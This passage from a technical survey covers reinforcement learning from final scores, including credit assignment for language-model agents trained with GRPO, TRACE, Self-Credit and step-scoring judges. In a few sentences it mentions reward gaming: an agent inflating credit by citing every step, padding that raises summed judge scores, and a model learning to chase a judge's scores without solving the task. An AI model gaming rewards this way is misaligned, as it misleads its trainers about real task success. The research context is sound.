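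Finding the best history-dependent policy in each round may also be intractable. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for cases where $\phi$ is a sum over steps and the agent can explore every component of $\phi$, but its regret grows somewhat faster with $N$.

### Why an agent should fit rewards and values together

For environments with too many states to count visits, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a set of candidate reward functions $R$ and a set of candidate value functions $f$, which could be neural networks. After each round, the agent picks the pair that maximises

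$$\lambda f(s_1) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}(f; R) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}(R)$$

The first term favours pairs that predict a high return from the starting state $s_1$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of this optimism. The second penalises violations of the Bellman equation, and the third penalises differences between the observed scores and the totals that $R$ predicts. The agent then runs $H$ episodes, following its new policy up to a different step in each one and a fixed reference policy after that. This helps it separate the contributions of individual steps.

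It might seem simpler to fit the rewards first and then use any standard algorithm. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail with only two steps and two candidate reward functions:

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

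Suppose the agent settles on the false function. It then chooses action 2 and gets a score of 0.39, exactly as the false function predicts. It has no reason to try action 1, so it loses 0.01 in every episode however long it trains. An agent that chooses rewards and values together avoids this loss. Once it has enough data, it compares the two explanations that fit and optimistically chooses the true one, because its best total is 0.40 rather than 0.39. The agent therefore tries action 1, and the score of 0.40 rules out the false function.

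With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the joint method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Here $d$ measures the size of the candidate sets. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability, measures how well a single dataset could cover everything that the agent's possible policies might do. It is at most the number of state-action pairs, because data spread evenly over 40 pairs contains each of them one time in 40. The bound is about $H$ times larger than the one for a comparable algorithm that sees per-step rewards.

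The guarantee assumes that the candidate sets contain good approximations of the true rewards and the best value function. It also needs a set of comparison functions rich enough to approximate one Bellman update of any candidate. If the environment's transitions are deterministic, the agent can do without the reward candidates and the comparison functions, because the value function alone determines the total score:

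$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left[Q(s_h, a_h) - V(s_{h+1})\right]$$

The agent then looks for a value function whose differences add up to the observed scores. This simpler method has the same kind of bound, with $H^4$ in place of $H^3$.

### Two steps that cancel out

Adding rewards together can also remove the information that makes a problem easy. Chen and colleagues construct a task with only two steps in which this happens. The agent picks a direction $a$ from a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space, and its reward depends on how close $a$ is to an unknown target direction $v$. The product $a \cdot v$ is 1 if they are the same and smaller otherwise. The average rewards for the two steps are

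$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 + a \cdot v + \max(0,\, a \cdot v - b)\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a \cdot v\right]$$

where $b$ is a threshold that only the target itself exceeds. When the two rewards are added, the terms in $a \cdot v$ cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[2 + \max(0,\, a \cdot v - b)\right]$$

With $b = 2/3$, the average total is about 0.78 for the target and 0.67 for every other direction, however close to the target, so an agent that sees only the total has to try the directions one by one. An agent that sees $r_2$ can work out how close each guess was and needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

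The set contains about $1.5^{d/2}$ directions. For $d = 100$, that is about 640 million, while $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 1 million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Doubling $d$ raises the number of directions to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ to 4 million.

This doesn't contradict the polynomial bound above, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is enormous in this task. No single dataset can cover hundreds of millions of separate choices well. Learning from per-step rewards succeeds because the second reward is a linear function of the agent's choice, and the sum of the rewards doesn't have this form.

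### Learning from recorded trajectories

The algorithms discussed so far let the agent choose what to try. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) determined, up to logarithmic factors, how many trajectories the agent needs when each has one score.

Unlike the optimistic online methods, their algorithm is pessimistic. It searches for rewards and values that fit the recorded scores but make its current policy seem as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and repeats. This protects it from choosing actions that look good only because the recordings contain too little evidence about them.

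The algorithm needs about $C H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy reaches a state and takes a particular action there more often than the recordings do. If the recordings come from random choices between two actions at every step of a fixed sequence, $C$ is 2. With 30 steps, only about one in a billion of these recordings would show the complete best trajectory, but the agent doesn't need one that does because it can combine totals from different trajectories, as with the three chores.

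No algorithm can do better than $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. With per-step rewards, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie prove their bound with a task in which the agent chooses between two actions at each of $H$ steps, and its choices have no effect on the next state. At every step, one of the actions is better by a small amount $\Delta$. The recorded score is either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that make its average equal the true sum. A rough version of the argument goes as follows:

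1. Changing one action changes the average score by $\Delta$, but individual scores differ from their average by about $H/2$. Detecting the change therefore takes on the order of $(H/\Delta)^2$ trajectories.
2. An agent that can't tell which actions are better gets about half of them wrong and loses about $H\Delta/2$ in total.
3. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the agent must be able to detect differences $\Delta$ of about $\varepsilon/H$.
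4. Substituting this for $\Delta$ in the first step gives $(H^2/\varepsilon)^2 = H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

The amount of data needed in this calculation depends heavily on the noise in the score. If the only noise came from adding up $H$ independent step rewards, scores would differ from their average by something like $\sqrt{H}$, and the same reasoning would give $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for this task. A consistent judge could therefore greatly reduce the data the agent needs. Seeing each step's reward would reduce the number further for this task, to about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ figure for per-step rewards comes from harder environments.

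The table below leaves out constants and allows a shortfall of $\varepsilon = 1$, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. The last row is for the harder case, where the score is 1 only if every step succeeds. Its objective is a probability of success, so its numbers are not on the same scale as the others.

| What the recordings contain | Growth | $H = 10$ | $H = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for every step | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 | 27,000 |
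| The sum of the rewards | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 | 810,000 |
| Whether every step succeeded | $2^H$ | about 1,000 | about 1.1 billion |

Longer episodes have higher totals, so a designer might accept a larger shortfall for them. If the accepted shortfall is 10% of the maximum score, the first two numbers for $H = 30$ fall to 3,000 and 90,000, but the second is still 30 times the first. Chen and colleagues scale the total reward to 1, so the exponents in their bound are not directly comparable with these.

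### Preferences between trajectories

People often find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one. Ren and Xie assume that a person who compares trajectories with total rewards $R^+$ and $R^-$ prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{\gamma R^+}}{e^{\gamma R^+} + e^{\gamma R^-}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Comparisons don't reveal whether all the totals are too high by the same amount, but this makes no difference to which policy is best. Their algorithm needs only a different formula for fitting the rewards, and the leading term of the guarantee still has the form $CH^4/\varepsilon^2$. Chen and colleagues likewise prove that their online bound carries over to preferences, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on how reliable the comparisons are.

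The constants in Ren and Xie's guarantee are less reassuring than its leading term, because they depend on $\gamma$ and $H$. For $\gamma = 1$ and $H = 10$, they multiply the required number of trajectories by about 44,000. The smallest multiplier is about $4.5H^2$, or 450 for ten steps, when $\gamma$ is about $2.4/H$. It grows when $\gamma$ is larger because very reliable choices don't show how much better one trajectory is, and when $\gamma$ is smaller because nearly random choices give little information. These are upper limits, so learning from preferences may take far fewer trajectories.

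### When every step has to succeed

The exponential growth in the last row of the table comes from a task that works like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps, the agent chooses between a right and a wrong action, and the score is 1 only if every choice is right. The recorded choices are random, so each action appears in about half of the recordings at every step. The recordings therefore cover the individual choices well ($C = 2$), but only one trajectory in $2^H$ has a score of 1.

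Until such a trajectory turns up, every score is 0 and rules out only one combination. Ren and Xie prove that $2^{H-2}$ recordings are not enough to guarantee an expected success probability within 1/8 of the best. That is 256 recordings for 10 steps and 268 million for 30. If the recordings instead showed whether each step was right, one would be enough to open the lock, because the agent would know which actions to switch. A score that counted the right steps would also make the problem easy, because the agent could solve for the right actions as it did for the chores.

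In Chatterji and colleagues' setting, the agent also receives only good-or-bad labels, yet its regret bound is polynomial in the number of steps. This is because their logistic model keeps the chance of success away from zero for every trajectory, and a small improvement always raises that chance a little. A lock has neither property, and imitating one with a logistic curve would take very large weights, which would make the factor $e^{B/2}$ so large that the bound would be useless.

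Ren and Xie identify conditions under which the cost becomes polynomial again. The agent must know the rule that combines step rewards into a score, and it must be possible to apply that rule backwards from the last step. If $u$ is the current step's reward and $v$ the score for the rest of the trajectory, the combined score must have the form

$$a(u)\,v + b(u)$$

with $a(u)$ between 0 and 1 and both functions changing smoothly with $u$. The sum ($u + v$) and the lock ($u \times v$) both have this form. The agent's candidate functions must also meet conditions similar to those for sums.

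Two further numbers then determine the cost. The first, $\kappa$, compares how much two candidate reward functions differ step by step with how much their scores differ on the recorded trajectories:

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \neq r'} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h (r_h - r'_h)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{score}_r - \text{score}_{r'})^2\right]}$$

A large $\kappa$ means that very different step rewards can produce almost the same scores. The second number, $\chi$, measures the same thing for the targets of the Bellman equation instead of the scores. If both are moderate, the number of trajectories needed grows polynomially with episode length.

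For the lock, $\kappa$ is at least $H \times 2^{H-1}$, which is 5,120 for 10 steps and about 16 billion for 30. $\chi$ depends on the chance of completing the remaining steps. If this chance is at least one half under all the values the algorithm considers, $\chi$ is at most 4. But if each remaining step halves the chance, $\chi$ can grow as $4^H$. So a task in which every step must succeed can be manageable if failures are rare, but usually isn't if many of the steps are uncertain.

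Other rules lose information in different ways. In a game that ends at the first negative reward, two steps worth 1 each followed by a failure worth −1 give the same score as ten steps worth 0.1 each. If the score is the highest reward in the trajectory and the last step always has the highest reward, the score contains no information about the earlier steps. This highest-reward rule also doesn't fit the required form. Ren and Xie don't claim that their conditions cover every objective an agent could learn efficiently.

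The lock's reward depends on history, but adding one bit to the state, "no mistakes so far", would make it Markovian. This helps only if the agent can observe the bit. If the lock has 30 steps, an agent that can choose its own actions but can't see the bit may have to try more than a billion combinations. If it can see the bit change, each failed attempt shows it the right action for the step where it went wrong, so it can open the lock after at most 30 failures.

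## Spreading a final score over many steps

An agent learns faster from feedback on how each step changed its chances of a good score than from the final score alone. When nobody supplies that feedback, researchers can try to estimate how much each step contributed to the score and train the agent on those estimates.

### Turning predictions into rewards

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, treat credit assignment as a prediction problem. A neural network learns from finished episodes to predict, after every step, what the final score will be. The new reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

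$$r_t = g(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t) - g(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

Suppose the coffee robot's owner scores each delivery out of 10, and one delivery gets a 3:

| Step | Predicted score afterwards | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | |
| Asks who wants coffee | 7 | +3 |
| Waits for the machine | 7 | 0 |
| Spills half the cup | 3 | −4 |
| Delivers the rest | 3 | 0 |

If the first step also gets the starting prediction of 4, the new rewards add up to the actual score. The method moves reward between steps without changing any episode's total, so if the network credits the wrong steps, learning is slower but the best policies stay the same.

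With perfect predictions, the average reward for a step is the difference between two successive action values, $Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero, so the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. But the difference depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so the new reward is generally non-Markovian even if the original was Markovian. Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept this because the new reward is no longer delayed.

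If the last state shows everything needed to predict the score, such as a half-empty cup on the desk, the network can rely on that state and ignore the spill. The last step is then blamed instead of the spill. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between successive steps.

An earlier version of the paper, *RUDDER* (2018), compares learning times on an artificial task with delayed rewards. At a delay of 35 steps, Monte Carlo learning, which averages complete returns, took about 13 times as long as RUDDER, and Q-learning took about 100 times as long. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed between delays of 10 and 50. On Atari games, RUDDER improved scores most where rewards came late.

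*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three later, simpler methods. The first fits step rewards to the total score, much as Efroni and colleagues do. The second gives every step an equal share of the total score, and the third fits the rewards of a random subset of steps to it.

### Raters who remember what they saw

An owner who has just watched the robot spill milk may judge the next cup more harshly. Most methods that learn rewards from human feedback rule this out, because they assume that a rater judges each step separately and adds up the results. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop this assumption. They write the score of a trajectory as

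$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The hidden state $h$ can stand for the rater's mood or for something in the world that the rater noticed, such as an order for coffee. The program has to learn $R$, $\delta$ and the starting value of $h$ from the scores alone. This problem resembles multiple instance learning, in which a program gets labels only for bags of items and has to infer a label for each item. Here the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items.

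Their best network is recurrent. After every step it updates a hidden state of two numbers, and it predicts the step's reward from that state and the step itself. Early and colleagues compared it with a network that had no memory, on five tasks where the agent's observations left out something the reward depended on. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's score (Lunar Lander uses a different scale):

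| Task | What determines the reward | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Standing on the treasure loses 1 per step up to step 50 and earns 1 after that | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | The treasure slides left and right | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | The treasure counts only after the agent has fetched a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | The treasure is worth more the longer the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.1 |
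| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft must land, wait 50 steps, then take off and hover | 2.3 | 0.5 |

They also tried training a network to predict only the total reward, then using the differences between successive predictions as the rewards for individual steps, as RUDDER does. The network predicted totals well but often got the individual rewards badly wrong. On the Timer task, its average error per step was about 100, compared with 0.07 for the best network.

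The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave the agents the hidden state, which supplies the memory that makes the reward Markovian. These agents performed almost as well as agents given the true rewards and hidden state, and did better on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly.

All the scores came from programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with scores from real people. The method did tolerate a fair amount of error in the scores. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to shuffle at least 30% of them before the best network did as badly as the memoryless one did with correct scores. The researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough memory for these tasks.

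### Equal credit for every word

Much of the current work on outcome rewards concerns language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program checks the final answer, and training makes successful text more likely. While a model is solving a maths problem, its state is the problem plus everything it has written. The state therefore contains the history, which makes the reward Markovian, but the reward comes very late. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a single answer can run from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agents that search the web or edit software may take 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens.

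A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate the value of each state, and GRPO replaces it with a comparison between several attempts at the same problem:

1. The model makes $G$ attempts at one problem.
2. A checker gives each attempt a score $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
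3. The advantage of an attempt is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations: $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$.
4. Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$.
5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

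usually minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. $L_i$ is the number of tokens in the attempt, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of a token divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't.

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the example of a question about when the man who was president of Notre Dame in 2012 began his term. He was chosen in 2004 and started in 2005. Suppose that a search agent makes four attempts. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

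| Attempt | What the agent does | Score | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds his name, repeats the same search, opens a page with the starting date, answers 2005 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Finds his name, opens the same page, misreads it, answers 2004 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Finds his name, reads only about his selection, answers 2004 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Looks up the wrong university, answers 2010 | 0 | −0.58 |

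Opening the right page gets +1.73 in the first attempt and −0.58 in the second, a total of 1.15. Finding the name gets 0.58 in total. The pointless repeated search gets 1.73, more than either, because it happened only in the attempt that succeeded. Over many groups, repeated searches would also appear in failed attempts and would no longer get more credit than the useful actions, so GRPO can still learn from equal credit, but it needs more attempts. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times noisier in a task of 100 turns than in a single answer.

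In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often equal credit is wrong in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Early in training, about 65% of the steps in successful attempts made no progress towards the goal, while 22% of the steps in failed attempts made some progress.

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO also learns nothing when all the scores in a group are the same, since every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 66% of groups of four attempts contain only failures.

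### Estimating what a step contributed

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a new way to assign credit for language models. One approach restarts the model from a point partway through an attempt and counts how many continuations succeed. If 3 in 10 succeed from just before a step and 6 in 10 from just after it, the step probably helped. Other approaches delete a step and check whether success becomes less likely. Some calculate Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all possible orders of the steps. Several train a predictor of the final result, as RUDDER does.

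Restarting works well for a maths problem but is often impossible for an agent that has already sent an email. Without restarts, the record of an attempt may not show which choices deserve credit. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors using a cue that its log doesn't record, and it always reaches its goal. The left door might work every day and the right door only on the days the robot chose it, or the reverse. The log fits both cases, so nobody can work out from the log which door is better. Zhang proves a general version of this and concludes that most estimates of credit are only proxies until someone checks them against real alternatives.

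**Progress towards a known answer.** Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the fact that the training program already has the correct answer. After each tool call, such as a search, they measure how likely a frozen copy of the original model would be to write that answer next. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

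$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap $d$ always earns 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 1 to 0.5. In the Notre Dame example, the numbers might be:

| Tool call | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.0 | |
| Search for the president's name | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Repeat the search | 2.0 | 0 |
| Open the page with the starting date | 0.5 | +1.39 |

The total, 2.08, depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless searches. Tao and colleagues also pass some credit back from the next two calls, because a search may list a page whose usefulness becomes clear only when the agent opens it. This slightly weakens the guarantee about totals. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Unlike plain GRPO, the method still distinguishes good steps from bad ones when every attempt in a group fails.

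On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, a model with 4 billion parameters went from 7.2% correct before training to 35.6%. Most of that gain came from the outcome reward, because GRPO alone reached 30.0%. Accuracy fell to 31.1% when the researchers gave the extra signal too much weight, and to 28.9%, below plain GRPO, when they passed credit back over too many calls. Each comparison rests on a single training run. The method suits questions with short answers, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work unchanged for a long piece of software, where many different outputs can be correct.

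**Steps that the agent cites.** In Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, the agent helps to assign its own credit. When its record of the task gets too long, it writes a summary to replace it and cites the earlier steps that provided important evidence. Steps it cites in a successful attempt get extra credit. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the training program also looks for similar steps that the agent cited in its other attempts at the same question:

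- If at least two successful attempts cite the step and no failed one does, its credit rises further.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it loses the extra credit.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, its penalty grows.

Models trained this way did better on BrowseComp-Plus than those trained with any of the other methods in the paper. One of those methods also used summaries but gave every step equal credit. It reached 32.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.6% for Self-Credit, so summaries alone don't explain the gain. The test had only 83 questions, though, so the difference of 8.5 percentage points amounts to about seven questions.

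Without the check against other attempts, the agent's citations helped only the larger model. With citations alone, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 41.0% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for summaries with equal credit, while the 8-billion-parameter model reached 28.9%, compared with 32.1%. Removing just the larger penalty for repeated failures lowered accuracy the most at both sizes, to 34.9% for the larger model and 26.5% for the smaller. Without that penalty, the smaller model learned to keep searching and failed to commit to an answer.

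**A map of all the attempts.** Cheng and colleagues combine the attempts at a task into one graph, merging any states that are identical. They then find the shortest known route from each state $s$ to the goal, $d(s)$, and give a step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$\omega^{\,d(s') + c}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the step, here 1, and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\omega = 0.9$, a step to a state one move from the goal earns 0.81, and a step to a state four moves away earns 0.59. A state with no known route counts as slightly further away than the most distant state that has one. The method compares each step with others from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore get credit, as long as another attempt reached the goal from the same place.

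Building the graph and computing the credit took about 0.13 seconds per training round, while generating the attempts took 217 seconds. The table compares all three methods with GRPO and with the strongest other training method in each paper. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. Results can't be compared across papers because the training data and test questions differ.

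| Method | Model size | Test | GRPO | Strongest other method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| Tao and colleagues | 30 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | 8 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | 32 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |
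| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 77.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 3 billion | Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 67.1 | 76.9 | 87.0 |

GiGPO was the strongest other method in Cheng and colleagues' tests. It also compares steps from the same state, but rates each step by whether the attempt containing it succeeded. On ALFWorld, comparing steps this way accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO, and the graph adds only 1 or 2 points. On web search, GiGPO scored below GRPO at both model sizes in Tao and colleagues' experiments and at the smaller size in Yin and colleagues', probably because a search agent rarely returns to exactly the same state.

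Merging states also assumes that they record everything that matters, so the method would mislead a coffee robot whose state was only its room.

### Judges for individual steps

A more direct solution is to have another model, called a process reward model, score every step. Some process reward models learn from people's ratings of individual steps. Others are trained on labels from outcome checks, which count a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. GRPO can use the resulting scores directly. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow.

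A judge can detect problems that an outcome check misses, such as faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. But adding up its scores can reward padding. Suppose one solution has three sound steps that score 0.95 each, and another has ten steps that score 0.9 each and one serious mistake that scores 0.1. The sums are 2.85 and 9.1, so the wrong solution scores higher. Zhang describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest score from the current step onwards, which gives 0.95 and 0.1 here. Good steps then can't make up for a mistake, but only if the judge detects it. A model trained on a judge's scores may also learn to get high scores instead of solving the task.

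Wang and colleagues limit the judge, a large language model, to two yes-or-no questions about each search round, whether it found new and relevant evidence and whether the agent reasoned correctly about what it had found. In a successful attempt, only rounds that get a yes on both share the credit. If the attempt's advantage is 1.73 and two of its four search rounds qualify, those two get 3.46 each and the others get nothing. The average is still 1.73, so a mistaken judge can credit the wrong round but can't turn a failed attempt into a success.

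Every round of a failed attempt gets equal blame. Wang and colleagues argue that a sensible search may fail because the document isn't in the collection. Yin and colleagues' method depended heavily on penalising repeated failures, which suggests that failures can still be informative when several attempts fail in the same way.

The judge agreed with human experts on 95% of 97 search rounds, but the gains in accuracy were small. On 400 difficult questions, Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy from GRPO's 29.9% to 31.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two methods that trained directly on step rewards did worse than GRPO on the larger model, at 28.8% and 29.2%. On the smaller model, one reached 22.2%, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' method, and the other reached 19.7%, below GRPO.

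Both of the judge's questions were necessary. Accuracy on the larger model fell to 29.2% with only the question about reasoning and to 28.6% with only the question about evidence. Both figures are below GRPO's accuracy without a judge.

Such a judge is a new external evaluator, because it is a separate model that uses its own knowledge to compute part of the training signal. This one had about 120 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the larger of the agents trained with it. The other methods bring in less from outside. Tao and colleagues' frozen model measures progress towards an answer that the outcome check already uses, Yin and colleagues' agent makes its own citations, and Cheng and colleagues' graph needs only the recorded attempts and their results. All of them still rely on an external check of the final outcome.

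A judge may not be an adequate substitute where no program can check the outcome. Wang and colleagues consider their method poorly suited to tasks such as creative writing because nobody can reliably say how much each step contributed. They also expect stronger agents to need more accurate judges, which may limit the gains as models improve.

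## When observations as well as rewards depend on history

Reward machines supply the memory that a history-dependent reward needs, but they are designed for environments where only the reward depends on history. Suppose the coffee machine clogs after heavy use and gives no visible sign of how close it is to clogging. The robot then needs its history to predict what will happen when it presses the button, as well as to judge whether anyone wants the cup.

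The general model for such cases is the non-Markovian decision process (NMDP). At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and takes an action $A_t$, and both the next observation and the reward can depend on everything so far:

$$O_{t+1} \sim p_t(\cdot \mid O_{1:t}, A_{1:t}), \qquad R_t = r_t(O_{1:t}, A_{1:t})$$

Here $O_{1:t}$ is the list of all observations up to step $t$. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*. The meaning of a user's "yes" depends on the question before it, and the user's satisfaction depends on the whole conversation.

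A table with an entry for every history would be far too large. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, there are $(|A||O|)^T$ histories of length $T$, so a robot with 4 actions and 10 possible observations has about $10^{32}$ histories of 20 steps.

### Memory as part of the policy

Instead of the full history, the agent can keep an agent state $S_t$, a summary with a limited number of possible values. It updates the summary from the previous one, its last action and the newest observation, and then chooses an action from the summary alone:

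$$S_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \phi(\cdot \mid S_t)$$

The policy therefore has two parts, a memory update $\nu$ and an action rule $\phi$. The summary might be the last four observations or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. For the clogging coffee machine, it could be the number of cups made since the last cleaning.

Kar and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by using a summary of its history (the agent state) when that summary and the current action determine both the reward and the probabilities of the next observation. One of their examples is a version of cart-pole in which the agent observes only the velocities of the cart and pole. If it knows their starting positions and its observations are exact, it can add up the velocities to work out their current positions. In a POMDP, the agent's belief about the hidden state is also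 a summary of this kind.

Usually, nobody knows a perfect summary of the history in advance. A common approach is to train the memory to predict future observations and then learn an action rule that uses it. This can waste memory on details that don't affect the reward. For example, a robot that passes a window every few minutes would have to keep track of the weather to predict what it will see there. Kar and colleagues skip the prediction step and train the memory and the action rule directly for reward.

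### A policy gradient without the Markov property

A policy gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the expected total reward, $J(\theta)$. This direction is the gradient, $\nabla J(\theta)$. The derivation has four steps:

1. $J(\theta)$ is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of each trajectory's probability times its total reward. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the reward of any given trajectory.
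2. The gradient of a probability $P$ equals $P \, \nabla \log P$. The gradient of $J$ is therefore the average of (total reward) × $\nabla \log P$, which the agent can estimate from trajectories it has experienced.
3. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \mu(o_1) \prod_{t=1}^{H} \nu_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\, \phi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{H-1} p_t(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

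Here $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the first observation and $H$ is the length of the episode. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, no matter how much of the history they depend on.

4. Rewards from before step $t$ cancel out on average, because the agent's choices at step $t$ can't affect them.

The result is the policy gradient theorem for NMDPs, where $R_{t:H}$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end:

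$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\Big(\nabla \log \nu_\theta(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t) + \nabla \log \phi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big)\right]$$

The Bellman equation needs the Markov property because it replaces everything that follows a state with a single value. This formula uses the rewards that actually followed, so it doesn't need that value.

The formula treats writing to memory like any other action. Suppose the coffee robot has one bit of memory. When it hears an order, it sets the bit to 1 with probability $e^x/(1+e^x)$, which is 50% at the start because $x = 0$. Later, in the kitchen, it makes a cup 70% of the time if the bit is 1 and 30% of the time if it is 0. A wanted cup earns 6, so the expected reward is 4.2 after writing a 1 and 1.8 after writing a 0. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $x$ is +0.5 for writing a 1 and −0.5 for writing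 a 0, which gives

$$0.5 \times 4.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times (-0.5) = 0.6$$

This is positive, so training raises $x$ and the robot learns to record orders. Nobody has told it that orders matter.

The algorithm, ASMPG (Agent State-Markov Policy Gradient), runs the current policy for one episode, computes the expression inside the brackets from that episode, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the resulting direction. Kar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared length of the gradient over $K$ episodes is at most about

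$$\frac{H^{3.5}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. To keep this bound the same for episodes twice as long, the agent needs 128 times as many of them.

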